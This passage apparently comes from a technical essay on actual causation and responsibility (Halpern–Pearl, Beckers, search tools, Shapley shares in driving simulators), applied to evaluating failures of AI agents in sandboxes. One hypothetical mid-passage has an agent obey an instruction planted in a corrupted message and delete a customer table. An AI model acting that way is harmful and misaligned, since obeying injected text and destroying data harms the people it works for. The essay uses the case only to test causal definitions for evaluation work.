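| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the timer that fires first | cause | cause | cause |
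| the wrong command that never takes effect | no cause | no cause | no cause |
| lightning, when a match would also have sufficed | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| loading a gun that nobody fires | cause | no cause | no cause |
| an antidote against poison that nobody added | cause | cause | part of a cause |

All three versions are still in use. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), for example, sets out all three for fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace how component faults combine.

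### Safeguards against faults that never occur

The antidote in the last row comes from an example known as bogus prevention. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote didn't cause the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is the same equation as in the forest fire example, where people call both the lightning and the match causes. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that no definition based only on the equations can match both judgments.

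Suppose an agent in a sandbox backs up a database before changing it. The disk could have failed but didn't, and the data survives. Under the modified definition, the backup and the healthy disk together are a cause of the survival, so the backup is part of a cause. An evaluator could then credit the agent's caution with protecting the data, even though the disk never failed.

Logging whether the agent restored any data from the backup solves this problem. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a similar variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, and they describe this solution as arguably preferable to their main one. The agent restored no data, so we can freeze the new variable at 0. The healthy disk is then a cause by itself, and the backup is no longer part of the cause.

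This doesn't help if the safeguard triggers the threat. Suppose a sandbox program tests recovery by wiping the disk, but only after it detects a backup. The agent makes a backup, the program wipes the disk, and the agent restores the data. Without the backup, the disk would not have been wiped. All three versions still count the backup as a cause of the data's survival, because with the wipe held fixed, the data survives only if there is a backup. In Halpern's version of this case, an assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, and he agrees that the verdict is counterintuitive.

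This case has the same structure as the timer case, with the backup in place of the timer and "no wipe" in place of "the wrong command takes effect". In both cases, the first event brings about the outcome and also blocks another route to it. Yet people want to call the timer a cause but not the backup.

### The appeal to what is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock's main solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean what usually happens, what a rule requires or how a device should work. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In bogus prevention, the witness for the antidote has poison and no antidote, while the real situation had an antidote and no poison. Each contains a different unusual thing, so neither is at least as normal as the other. The witness therefore doesn't count, and the antidote is not a cause.

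*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) treats the triggered threat similarly, by adding that the poisoner doesn't normally act unless the antidote is there. In the sandbox, a wipe without a backup would break the wiping program's rule, so an evaluator can reject that witness as abnormal, and the backup is then not a cause.

Applied strictly, the same reasoning rules out the timer as a cause by itself. The timer's witness is a run in which the session stays alive, the agent sends the wrong command and the command does nothing, which violates the equation for W. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that situations which follow the equations are typical unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The witness is therefore more normal than the real run in one way (the timer works) and less normal in another (a live session ignores a command), so the two runs can't be ranked by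 normality. As in the coarse model, the two faults together become the cause, because a run with neither fault is perfectly normal.

Halpern and Hitchcock used the 2005 definition, which avoids the problem because it lets us suppose that the agent sent the right command. The 2015 definition does not allow this supposition, so anyone who combines it with a ranking has to decide that an ignored command is no stranger than the faulty timer. That is defensible because networks often lose commands, but it is a judgment about sandboxes that does not follow from the equations.

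Critics object that norms make causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, and that actual causation is a more specialised notion that people use to assign responsibility after the fact. They also point to evidence that people rely on norms. In Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's study of the receptionist who ran out of pens, participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor, who broke the rule, and −1.2 for the assistant. When the rules allowed both to take pens, people blamed the professor less and the assistant more, although the assistant had done nothing different.

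This reply is reasonable, but it requires the norms to exist before anyone assigns the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm such as "don't cause problems" is useless here, because we can't tell who broke it without already knowing the cause. The timer in the constructed case is faulty only because the documented limit was an hour. If the documented limit had been six minutes, the timer would have worked correctly and the agent would have been too slow.

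### Beckers's counterexample and the reply

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), the philosopher Sander Beckers rejects the modified definition for a different reason. Beckers returns to the loaded gun, but now the third man shoots only if the second doesn't. As before, the second man doesn't shoot and the third kills the prisoner. The loaded gun never fires, so loading it should still not be a cause. But under the modified definition, it is now part of one. If the first man hadn't loaded the gun and the second had pulled the trigger, the third wouldn't have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the loading and the second man's not shooting together form a cause.

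A sandbox can easily have this structure. Suppose the agent writes a faulty script, but the scheduler that should run it doesn't start, so a watchdog program (a monitor that shuts down stalled sessions) ends the run. By the adapted formula, the watchdog's shutdown has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the idle scheduler and the agent's script have 1/2 each, even though the script never ran.

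Halpern usually answers counterexamples by adding a variable for the mechanism, and that works here. Here, the new variable records whether the script did any damage. It did none, so we can freeze the variable at 0. Starting the scheduler is then enough to prevent the failure, so the idle scheduler is a cause by itself and the script is not part of any cause. W has the same effect in the timer model.

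Beckers considers the need for the extra variable a weakness. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* he works through six variants of the loaded-gun equation. Under the modified definition, whether the loading is a cause changes with how the other two people's actions depend on each other, even when the same people shoot. Under Beckers's preferred definition, the loading is a cause exactly when the second man fires the loaded gun.

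Under the definition that Beckers recommends in 2023, a cause must belong to a set of events that all happened and that together guarantee the outcome, and the set must no longer guarantee it without the cause. A chain of such steps can connect a cause to a distant outcome. The definition also requires that a different value of the cause would not have led to the outcome by the same route. In the timer case, the early timer guarantees the kill and the kill guarantees the failure, so the timer is a cause. The wrong command could have produced the failure only in a live session, and the session wasn't live, so the command is not a cause. The definition gives this intuitive verdict without requiring us to imagine a live session that ignores a command, so the problem with normality doesn't arise.

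*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) bases a newer definition on the purpose of causal claims, which Beckers takes to be communicating and learning causal models. The definition allows equations that permit more than one result. For the timer, it would remove the link from W to F, so that a killed session always fails and any other session may pass or fail. The run might then have passed without the early timer, which makes the timer a cause. Beckers reports that the definition's verdicts are almost identical to those of his earlier one.

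Another of his counterexamples, from Rosenberg and Glymour, is harder to answer. A gang leader orders his men to join him in a murder, they obey, and any one of them would have been enough to kill the victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have acted without his order. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable and say that Halpern accepts it. In a sandbox, a corrupted message might break the test and also contain an instruction to delete the customer table, which the agent follows. If either the message or the deletion is enough to fail the run, only the message is a cause under the modified definition. Adding variables for "message alone", "deletion alone" and "both", as in the forest fire example, would make the deletion a cause too. But an evaluator would add them only if they already thought that the agent's obedience mattered.

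*Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on one definition of actual cause, and it lets the user supply the central test. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that some authors now argue for several notions of actual cause. For sandbox failures, the choice of definition matters less in practice than the debate suggests. If the log records which faults took effect, the modified definition and Beckers's definition agree on the timer, the unused configuration file and the faulty script.

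Even with a better log, evaluators still have to decide which alternative actions count. The modified definition accepts any alternative that would have prevented the outcome, however unlikely the agent was to find it. Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. Under the definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because some code would have worked. Halpern and Pass think it is more reasonable to ask what Bob would have entered if he had stayed.

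The model of the timer avoids this problem only because A has two values, the right command and the wrong one, whereas a language-model agent can send any text. Suppose the agent could have reset the timer with some obscure command and then corrected the address. Once the model includes that command, the agent's choice becomes a but-for cause of the failure, and so does every other choice that left the timer running. Before using the definition to blame an agent, an evaluator therefore has to decide which commands the agent could reasonably have been expected to try.

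## What it costs to compute a cause: simulated controllers and search tools

After choosing the variables and the alternative actions that count, an evaluator still has to find the witness, the set of variables to freeze. This was easy in the timer case because the model had five variables and freezing one of them, the effect of the wrong command, was enough. A real sandbox may log dozens of variables, and the witness could be any combination of them. Theorists have worked out how hard this search is in the worst case, and several groups have written tools that look for causes in simulated systems.

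### How hard it is to decide a cause

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by plugging it in, but finding one that works can take much longer, because a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. All known methods take exponential time on some formulas.

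Three other classes matter for causation:

- **co-NP** contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. An example is "does every assignment make this formula false?", since a single assignment that makes it true settles the matter.
- **Dᴾ** contains the problems that join an NP question to a co-NP question. To decide whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members, one has to establish that there is a group of ten and that there is no group of eleven.
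- **Σ₂ᴾ**, at the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Even if somebody supplies the right choice, checking it is a co-NP problem.

Under the modified definition, condition AC2 requires that a witness exist. Checking a proposed witness takes one recomputation, so AC2 is in NP. The minimality condition, AC3, is in co-NP. Halpern proves that deciding both together is Dᴾ-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class Dᴾ. For a single event, the problem is NP-complete because there are no smaller parts to rule out.

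The older definitions are harder to apply because a witness is harder to check. The outcome has to persist for every combination of other variables that one returns to their actual values, and this requirement moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| Version | Single event | Combination of events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables have two values | does not arise, since every cause is a single event |
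| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | Dᴾ-complete |

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* introduced the class D₂ᴾ, the second-level counterpart of Dᴾ, to describe the complexity of the updated definition. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had shown earlier that, with two-valued variables, one can drop the "every combination" check from the original definition without changing what counts as a cause. The 2005 update, which stopped an unfired gun from counting as a cause, added a second check of this kind, over the variables that one supposes to be different. That check remains even when all variables have two values, so the update made causes harder to compute.

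Computing a degree of responsibility requires finding k, the smallest number of other changes that make the outcome depend on the event. Chockler and Halpern do this by binary search. In the 11–0 election, the search can test whether a given voter becomes decisive after five changes (yes), two (no) and four (no), so k = 5. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so a model with a thousand variables needs about ten.

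But each question is about as hard as deciding whether something is a cause. Under the original definition, each is in NP if every variable has two values and in Σ₂ᴾ otherwise. The two-valued case covers hardware, where every signal is 0 or 1, which is why Chockler and colleagues use a simpler definition of cause there. Under the updated definition, each question is in Σ₂ᴾ for single events and in D₂ᴾ for combinations. The degree of blame needs a separate calculation for every situation the evaluator thinks possible, but these calculations are independent, so a computer can run them all at once.

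### Why freezing variables makes the problem hard

To prove that a problem is at least as hard as SAT, one shows how to turn any SAT formula into an instance of it. Halpern does this with a very simple causal model. In a sandbox version, a master switch X₀ starts n services, X₁ to Xₙ, so Xᵢ = X₀ for each service. The run passes if the switch is on and the running services satisfy some rule φ, so Y = X₀ ∧ φ. In the recorded run the switch is off, so no service is running and the run fails. The problem is to decide whether the switch being off is a cause of the failure.

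Suppose φ requires exactly one of services 1 and 2 to be running. If we turn the switch on, both start and the run still fails. If we also freeze service 2 at its actual value, off, only service 1 starts and the run passes. The switch is therefore a cause, and the witness consists of the switch's new setting and the frozen service.

The same reasoning works for any rule. With the switch on, frozen services are off and the others are on, so choosing which services to freeze assigns true or false to each variable of φ. The switch is a cause exactly when some assignment satisfies φ. A program that could quickly decide causation in every model could therefore solve SAT quickly. A variant of the model with one more variable shows that checking minimality is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

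In this model, all the difficulty comes from choosing what to freeze. The but-for test for the switch takes one recomputation. Individual cases can also be easy even when the worst case is hard, and most sandboxes are not built to encode difficult logic puzzles. But an evaluator can't assume that a method that was quick on one log will be quick on the next.

### From calculations to replays

These results assume that the evaluator has the equations and can recompute the outcome quickly. In a sandbox, the evaluator often has no equation for the agent, and each recomputation requires a slow replay.

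Suppose the evaluator suspects that one event caused the failure, and the model has 20 other variables with two values each. The evaluator could hold any subset of those 20 variables fixed, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. At one minute per replay, trying them all for this one event would take about two years. To find every possible cause among all 21 variables, the evaluator would have to consider changing, freezing or leaving alone each one, which gives 3²¹ combinations, or more than 10 billion.

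Some of these replays are unnecessary. A variable that doesn't depend on the suspect keeps its actual value anyway, so freezing it makes no difference. If only eight of the 20 variables depend on the suspect, 256 replays are enough, and they take a little over four hours. However, the evaluator has to know which variables those are, and the shortcut doesn't help with Halpern's model, where every service depends on the switch.

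A cruder shortcut is to freeze at most two variables at a time. This requires 211 replays (one with nothing frozen, 20 with one variable frozen and 190 with two), which take about three and a half hours. If the agent's choices are partly random and the evaluator repeats each replay ten times, the total is about 35 hours.

The limit would not have mattered in the timer case, where freezing one variable was enough. But suppose the faulty timer had killed the session when the agent had three wrong commands queued, any one of which would have failed the run. To show that the timer caused the failure, the evaluator has to freeze the effects of all three commands. An evaluator who stops at two will wrongly conclude that the timer was not a cause.

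An evaluator who goes on to test pairs of events will find that the run passes when they repair the timer and correct the first command, while freezing the effects of the other two commands. The minimality condition should exclude this pair because the timer is a cause by itself, but the evaluator has already rejected the timer, so the pair looks minimal. They will then report the agent's first command as part of the cause, although it never took effect. Limiting the search can therefore lead to false accusations as well as missed causes.

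### Solvers for systems with known equations

If the evaluator does have the equations, a solver can do the search without any replays. SAT solvers have been improved over decades and handle many large formulas well, even though SAT is hard in the worst case. According to *Searching for Actual Causes*, Amjad Ibrahim, Simon Rehwald and Alexander Pretschner translated the Halpern–Pearl definition into SAT in 2019, so that a standard solver could check a suspected cause. In 2020 Ibrahim and Pretschner recast the task as integer linear programming, a form of optimisation over whole numbers, which lets a solver find the smallest cause rather than check one the user proposes. Ibrahim and other colleagues also wrote tools that translate existing models of computer systems into causal models.

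Both solver methods need the complete equations, and every variable must have exactly two possible values. They suit a circuit or a diagram of possible attacks on a server, but not a moving vehicle, whose position can take many values, or an agent whose policy is a neural network that nobody can write as a short formula.

### Three simulated controllers

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, avoid the need for the agent's equations by searching a collection of recorded runs. They look for the earliest bad decision that led a controller to fail. They adapt the Halpern–Pearl conditions into a formula of the form ∃τ ∃τ′ ∀τ″, "there is a run, and there is another run, such that for all runs":

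- There is a run τ in which the suspected decision occurs and the failure follows.
- There is a run τ′ in which neither the decision nor the failure occurs.
- In every run τ″ that matches τ on the variables along the causal path but differs elsewhere, the decision is again followed by the failure.

The formula contains numbers such as positions and speeds, so a plain SAT solver isn't enough. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas with arithmetic. They leave out the minimality condition to simplify the problem. They also describe the problem as Dᴾ-complete, but they start from the conditions of the original definition, under which the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general.

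Z3 becomes slow when the collection of runs is large, so the program also uses a technique called abstraction-refinement. It first looks for τ and τ′ in a small sample of the runs. If it finds them there, they also exist in the full collection. Otherwise, it enlarges the sample and tries again. For the "for all" condition, it instead merges states that lie close together to build a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real one. If the condition holds for this model, it also holds for the real runs. If the condition fails, the program removes the merged states that don't correspond to anything real and repeats the check. It never merges states that differ in the suspected decision, since that would hide the difference it is looking for.

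Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any cause the procedure reports satisfies their conditions, but the procedure may run forever without finding a cause, even when one exists. On Lunar Lander, one of their three test systems, the technique handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds on one core of an Apple laptop processor. Without the technique, Z3 exceeded a 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. An ordinary data search, which looks through the runs for ones that meet the conditions, did not exceed the limit until 55,000 runs.

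The size of the first sample also affects how long the search takes. On 1,000 runs of another system, Mountain Car, the data search took 28 rounds of refinement and about a second when it started with 1 per cent of the runs, but only two rounds and a tenth of a second when it started with 10 per cent. All these times exclude producing the runs. If each run took a minute, as it might with a language-model agent, generating 80,000 one after another would take almost eight weeks.

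**Mountain Car.** A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right within 100 steps. At each step the controller, a neural network, accelerates left, accelerates right or does nothing. The simulator computes the next position and velocity as

pos(t + 1) = pos(t) + vel(t)

vel(t + 1) = vel(t) + 0.001 · action(t) − g · cos(3 · pos(t)).

The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. In one run, the car accelerated to the right at the first step and never reached the flag. In a successful run from the same starting point, it first accelerated to the left and built up momentum on the opposite slope. The method identifies the first acceleration to the right as the cause of the failure.

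In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad at position 0 using a main engine and two side engines. In strong wind from the left, some controllers overused the right engine and drifted too far to the left. Two runs reached the horizontal position −0.32 with the same settings. One controller then fired the left engine and landed at −0.02, close enough to the centre. The other fired the main engine and ended at −0.36, off the pad. The method identifies the decision to fire the main engine as the cause.

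The F-16 autopilot uses model predictive control rather than a neural network, which means it repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the aircraft. In one failed run, it had to climb from altitude 1,450 to 1,800. It set the throttle to 0.64, went to full throttle at the next step and pulled the nose up to nearly 45 degrees. It then pushed the nose down so hard that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air reached −17 degrees, past the aircraft's limit of −15. A gentler run that began at the same altitude and speed, but with no throttle, succeeded. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that the first throttle decision caused the failure. In other failed runs, an aircraft that had to climb from a low speed lowered its nose to avoid stalling and then ran out of time. The method attributes those failures to lowering the nose.

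### What the comparisons establish

In all three cases the cause is plausible, but the comparison behind it is less strict than an intervention. Halpern's definition changes one event and keeps the other equations fixed, so the same policy would respond to the new situation. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour compare one recorded run with another, and the second run may come from a different policy. They used 47 neural networks for Mountain Car and more than 570 for Lunar Lander. The lander that fired its left engine had a different controller from the one that fired its main engine, so it may have landed because its later actions were also better. If the first controller had fired its left engine once and then followed its own policy again, the lander might still have missed the pad.

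The F-16 runs have a similar problem. They differ in throttle at the first step, and at the second step one autopilot used full throttle and moved the elevator to −25, while the other used no throttle and moved it to −12. Comparing the runs doesn't show which difference mattered. An evaluator with access to the simulator could find out by changing only the first throttle setting and letting the same autopilot continue.

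The "for all" condition ought to guard against such accidents, but it has nothing to test in the worked Mountain Car example. Every variable there lies on the causal path, so no run can match the first one along the path and differ elsewhere. The verdict is based on one failed run and one successful one. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour say they look for causes only within a given set of runs, and an ideal check would need all possible runs. The method is a good way to find decisions worth replaying, but it can't substitute for replaying them.

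### What the simulator cannot be blamed for

Each study also fixes in advance which quantities can be causes. As in the earlier sandbox examples, anything in the context counts as background.

| System | What the controller decides | What the model treats as given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | direction of acceleration | starting position and velocity, gravity |
| Lunar Lander | which engine to fire | wind, gravity, turbulence |
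| F-16 | throttle and control surfaces | starting altitude, speed and orientation, engine lag |

This makes sense for Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, who want to find and repair bad decisions by controllers, but it fixes the answer in advance for an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent or the simulator was at fault. Their Lunar Lander runs use wind settings of 0, 5, 10 and 15. If the lander's specification limited winds to 10 but a configuration error set the wind to 15, the method would still report an engine decision as the cause, provided some other controller had landed in the same wind.

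To test whether the simulator caused the failure, the evaluator has to make the wind an endogenous variable and replay the run with a permitted value. If the same controller then lands safely, the wind is a but-for cause of the failure. The engine decision may also be a but-for cause, in which case the evaluator has to use the specification to decide whether the controller or the simulator was at fault.

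Starting conditions and wind are recorded as values that someone could change, but other parts of the simulator are harder to see. For example, the number 0.001 in the Mountain Car equation sets the strength of the engine. If a programmer had meant to write 0.002, every run would use the wrong physics, and the method would still find bad decisions by the controller. It can't identify the equation as a cause because actual causes are events, meaning variables with particular values. The evaluator can add a variable for engine strength, but only if they already suspect a problem there. The limit of 100 steps is also hard to question because it is part of what counts as failure in this study. If a car would have reached the flag at step 105, the method would attribute the failure to its driving, even if the limit was a mistake.

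### Searching by intervention

Samuel Reyd, Ada Diaconescu and Jean-Louis Dessalles take a more direct approach in *Searching for Actual Causes*. Their programs choose interventions, apply them to a model or simulator and check whether the outcome still occurs. They search for all the causes under the modified definition, not only the smallest. To limit the number of interventions, they use beam search, which builds up combinations one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step. The number kept is called the beam size.

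They illustrate the search on Suzy and Billy's bottle. In terms of the equivalent timer case, and with a beam size of 3, it runs like this:

1. The program changes one variable at a time. It repairs the timer, keeps the session alive, corrects the agent's command, or makes the wrong command take effect. The run fails every time.
2. It ranks these four interventions by a rule of thumb, here "the fewer variables equal to 1, the better", and drops the last one.
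3. It extends each of the other three by a second variable, either changed or frozen, which gives 18 combinations. The run passes if the program repairs the timer and freezes the effect of the wrong command. It also passes if the program keeps the session alive and freezes the same effect.
4. The run passes as well if the program repairs the timer and corrects the command. But this combination changes the timer and something else, and the timer is already a cause by itself, so the program discards it as not minimal.

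The search returns the early timer and the killed session as causes, each with the effect of the wrong command held fixed, which agrees with the definition.

A second algorithm works backwards from the outcome, using a diagram of which variables depend directly on which. The failure depends directly on the killed session and the effect of the wrong command, so the program tries those two first and finds that the killed session is a cause. It then replaces the killed session with the variable it depends on, the timer, and finds the second cause. It never tests the agent's command. On this example, the first algorithm called the model 33 times with no limit on the beam, and the backward search called it four times. Reyd and colleagues prove that the backward search, when run in full, finds exactly the causes that the definition gives.

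### Accuracy and running time

The main test is a model of attackers who try to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers, it has more than 100 variables. The backward search found every cause in an average of 0.02 seconds with two attackers, 0.15 seconds with five and 1.23 seconds with ten. The plain beam search did much worse on the larger models. With five attackers and a beam size of 8, it scored 90 points lower than the backward search on a 100-point measure of how well the list of causes matched the correct one.

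These times are short because the model is a set of simple formulas. The search with ten attackers called the model about 60,000 times, which would take six weeks if each call were a one-minute sandbox replay. The 500 or so calls for two attackers would take more than eight hours. The number of calls is therefore a better guide than these running times to how long a search would take in a sandbox.

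Reyd and colleagues compared their programs with the integer-programming method on the task of finding only the smallest cause, using models with up to 15 attackers. The backward search found a cause of the right size every time. It was faster than integer programming with small or medium beam sizes, but not with a beam size of 256 on the largest models.

The key-theft model favours the backward search, as Reyd and colleagues acknowledge, so they also generated 300 small random models with five to ten variables. Both algorithms found every cause in all 300 when run without limits. The backward search usually needed fewer calls, but the plain beam search needed fewer when every cause was a single event.

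The random models also show what happens if the evaluator limits the search to interventions that change or freeze no more than a set number of variables in total.

| Plain beam search | Models with all causes found and no wrong ones | Median calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at most 2 variables | 56% | 70 |
| at most 3 variables | 76% | 250 |
| at most 5 variables | 95% | 935 |
| no limit | 100% | 1,342 |

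With a limit of two variables, the search was wrong or incomplete in almost half of these models, even though none had more than ten variables. It may do better in real sandboxes, since many faults can be repaired with a single change. But Reyd and colleagues know of no real system for which anyone has written down a causal model and its correct causes, so nobody can yet measure how often such limits matter in practice.

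The backward search is also sensitive to mistakes in the diagram. When Reyd and colleagues added up to two false dependencies per variable, the search still found every cause but needed about twice as many calls. When they removed up to one real dependency per variable, it found the full list of causes in only 40 per cent of the models, and in 14 per cent when they removed up to two. An undocumented link in a sandbox, such as a logging program that shares memory with the agent, can hide a cause. If an evaluator isn't sure whether two parts of the sandbox are connected, it is safer to draw the connection.

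### Agents that behave differently each time

If the agent or the simulator is partly random, one replay doesn't establish that an intervention works. The evaluator has to run the replay repeatedly and decide how low the failure rate must be for the intervention to count as successful. A third algorithm in *Searching for Actual Causes* tracks a range of plausible failure rates for each intervention. It stops testing an intervention once the whole range is on one side of the threshold, as it might be after 30 straight failures, and spends the remaining replays on the uncertain ones.

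In the key-theft model, this saved up to 37 per cent of the calls with little loss of accuracy, although on the smallest model it sometimes used more calls than a fixed number of repeats. On the random models, with an average budget of 200 repeats per intervention, the algorithm used about a third of the calls when each variable had a 2 per cent chance of taking a wrong value, and 85 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. With a budget of 50, it saved almost no calls.

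The threshold mattered more than the sampling method. With 10 per cent noise, the search got all the causes right in about 70 per cent of the models when a repair had to bring the failure rate below 30 per cent, but in less than 40 per cent of them when it had to bring the rate below 15 per cent. At that noise level, many runs fail for unrelated reasons even after the right repair, so a strict threshold rejects repairs that work. The same would happen with a language-model agent that fails a fifth of its runs in a sandbox with no faults. Repairing a broken timer could never bring its failure rate below 15 per cent, so the search would wrongly rule out the timer as a cause. The algorithm can't choose a suitable threshold, so the evaluator first has to measure how often the agent fails when nothing is wrong with the environment.

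### Using the package on a sandbox

Reyd and colleagues have published their algorithms as a Python package, "actualcauses". The user supplies the variables, their possible values and a function that applies an intervention and returns whether the outcome still occurs, but doesn't need to supply the system's equations. The function can run a simulator, which makes the package easier to apply to an agent test than the earlier solvers. The backward search also needs the dependency diagram.

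The user also has to supply a heuristic for ranking unsuccessful interventions, and Reyd and colleagues offer no general method for constructing one. In related work on a simulated flock that collides with an obstacle, they used the distance between the agents and the obstacle's centre, because a near miss is closer to success than a direct hit. A coding test could use the number of unit tests that still fail. If the grader reports only pass or fail, there is no information to guide the search. Under that condition, the beam search found the full list of causes in 59 per cent of the random models with a beam size of 4 and in 83 per cent with a beam size of 256.

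The package handles only variables with a limited set of values, so the evaluator has to reduce a language-model agent's free-form messages to a few options, such as "right command" and "wrong command". The search then depends on which alternatives the evaluator decided the agent could reasonably have tried.

The simulator has to support strange interventions, such as the live session that ignores a command in the timer case. If the evaluator can only turn each fault on or off, the search will find that repairing the timer makes no difference unless the search also corrects the agent's command.

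## Simulated traffic crashes: what each agent could have known and prevented

The controllers in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander acted alone, but on a road several agents act at once, and an evaluator may want to divide the responsibility for a crash among them. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a total among contributors. It covers three crashes based on scenarios from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and reproduced in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving.

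| Crash | Result | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car hits a pedestrian standing in its lane while another car drives alongside | 1 for the car that hits the pedestrian, 0 for the other | 3.0 seconds |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while an SUV drives in the motorcycle's lane | 1/2 each for the car and the motorcycle, 0 for the SUV | 88.5 seconds |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck's lane and hits the truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.6 seconds |

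Niu and colleagues call these numbers degrees of responsibility, but they differ from Chockler and Halpern's measure of that name. "Share" is a clearer word because the numbers always add up to 1.

To compute the shares, Niu and colleagues take the last ten seconds before the crash and lay a grid over the road, with cells one vehicle long and one lane wide. At each step a vehicle can stop or move forward, either straight or diagonally, and the model assumes that the move always succeeds. The program works through the recorded steps one at a time:

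1. It places every vehicle where it really was.
2. It lets some group of vehicles take the safest action available while the others repeat what they did.
3. From the next step on, it lets every vehicle drive as safely as possible.
4. It calculates the probability of a crash.

The program repeats this for every possible group and adds up the probabilities over all the steps. It then uses the Shapley value to turn these totals into shares.

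In the pedestrian crash, the car drives through three cells before it reaches the pedestrian. Its actions in the first two make no difference, because it can still stop in the third. In the third, driving on makes the crash certain and stopping prevents it, whatever the other car does, so this car gets all the responsibility. Speed doesn't matter, because a car on this grid can stop within one step. With a real car, speeding may make the crash unavoidable much earlier.

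The truck gets no share because the model gives it no alternative to cruising in its lane. If it could have braked in time, it and the SUV would each have had a share of 1/2, like the car and the motorcycle. The result depends on which alternative actions the modeller allows, as it did for the agent that might have reset the faulty timer.

### A pedestrian the car cannot see

Suppose a simulator fault in the pedestrian crash had left the pedestrian out of the camera image while they were standing in the road. The car's policy is to brake whenever the car sees a pedestrian, but the car sees an empty lane, so it drives on.

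Let H = 1 if the simulator hides the pedestrian, B = 1 if the car brakes and C = 1 if there is a collision. The equations are B = ¬H and C = ¬B, and in this run H = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. If the simulator had shown the pedestrian, the car would have braked and avoided the collision. Braking while the pedestrian was still hidden would also have avoided it. The hidden pedestrian and the failure to brake are therefore both but-for causes of the collision, each with degree of responsibility 1.

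The method of Niu and colleagues also gives the car a share of 1, and it can't give the simulator a share because it counts only vehicles as contributors. Adding the simulator as a contributor wouldn't change the result. If the simulator reveals the pedestrian at the last step, the car still repeats its recorded action and crashes. Revealing the pedestrian earlier makes no difference, because the method already lets every vehicle drive as safely as possible from the next step on, so the car would avoid the crash either way. The method calculates the safest action from everyone's true position, regardless of what the car saw. This is reasonable when drivers can see each other clearly, but here it holds the car fully responsible for an artifact of the simulator.

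### The Shapley value for two cars

A contributor's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all possible orders of adding the contributors. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example with two self-driving cars at a snowy junction. Neither car brakes, and they crash. Braking would have had a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop car 1 and a 60 per cent chance of failing to stop car 2. The cars crash only if neither stops.

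For each group of cars J, let v(J) be the lowest possible probability of a crash if the cars in J act as they did and the others do their best to avoid it:

- If both cars try to stop, v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- If only car 2 tries to stop, v({1}) = 0.6.
- If only car 1 tries to stop, v({2}) = 0.2.
- If neither tries to stop, v({1, 2}) = 1.

There are two orders. If we add car 1 first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it to 1. If we add car 2 first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 then raises it to 1. Car 1's value is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.4 and 0.08, which is 0.24. Car 1 gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. With n contributors, the formula is

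φᵢ = Σ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! · (v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)),

where the sum runs over every group J that doesn't include i.

The two values add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars couldn't have removed, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. Niu and colleagues rescale their values to add up to 1. Doing that here would give about 0.73 and 0.27 and would hide the part due to the snow.

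Suppose the test was meant to take place on a dry road, where either car would always stop if it braked, and the snow was a mistake in the simulator's settings. If we add the road as a third contributor, car 1 gets about 0.51, car 2 about 0.31 and the road about 0.17. But neither car braked, so the snow had no effect on this run, and removing it alone would not have prevented the crash. The road gets a share because it would have mattered if one or both cars had braked. The Shapley value measures influence over possible outcomes, so an evaluator shouldn't take the road's share as evidence that the snow contributed to this crash.

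### Counting changes and measuring power

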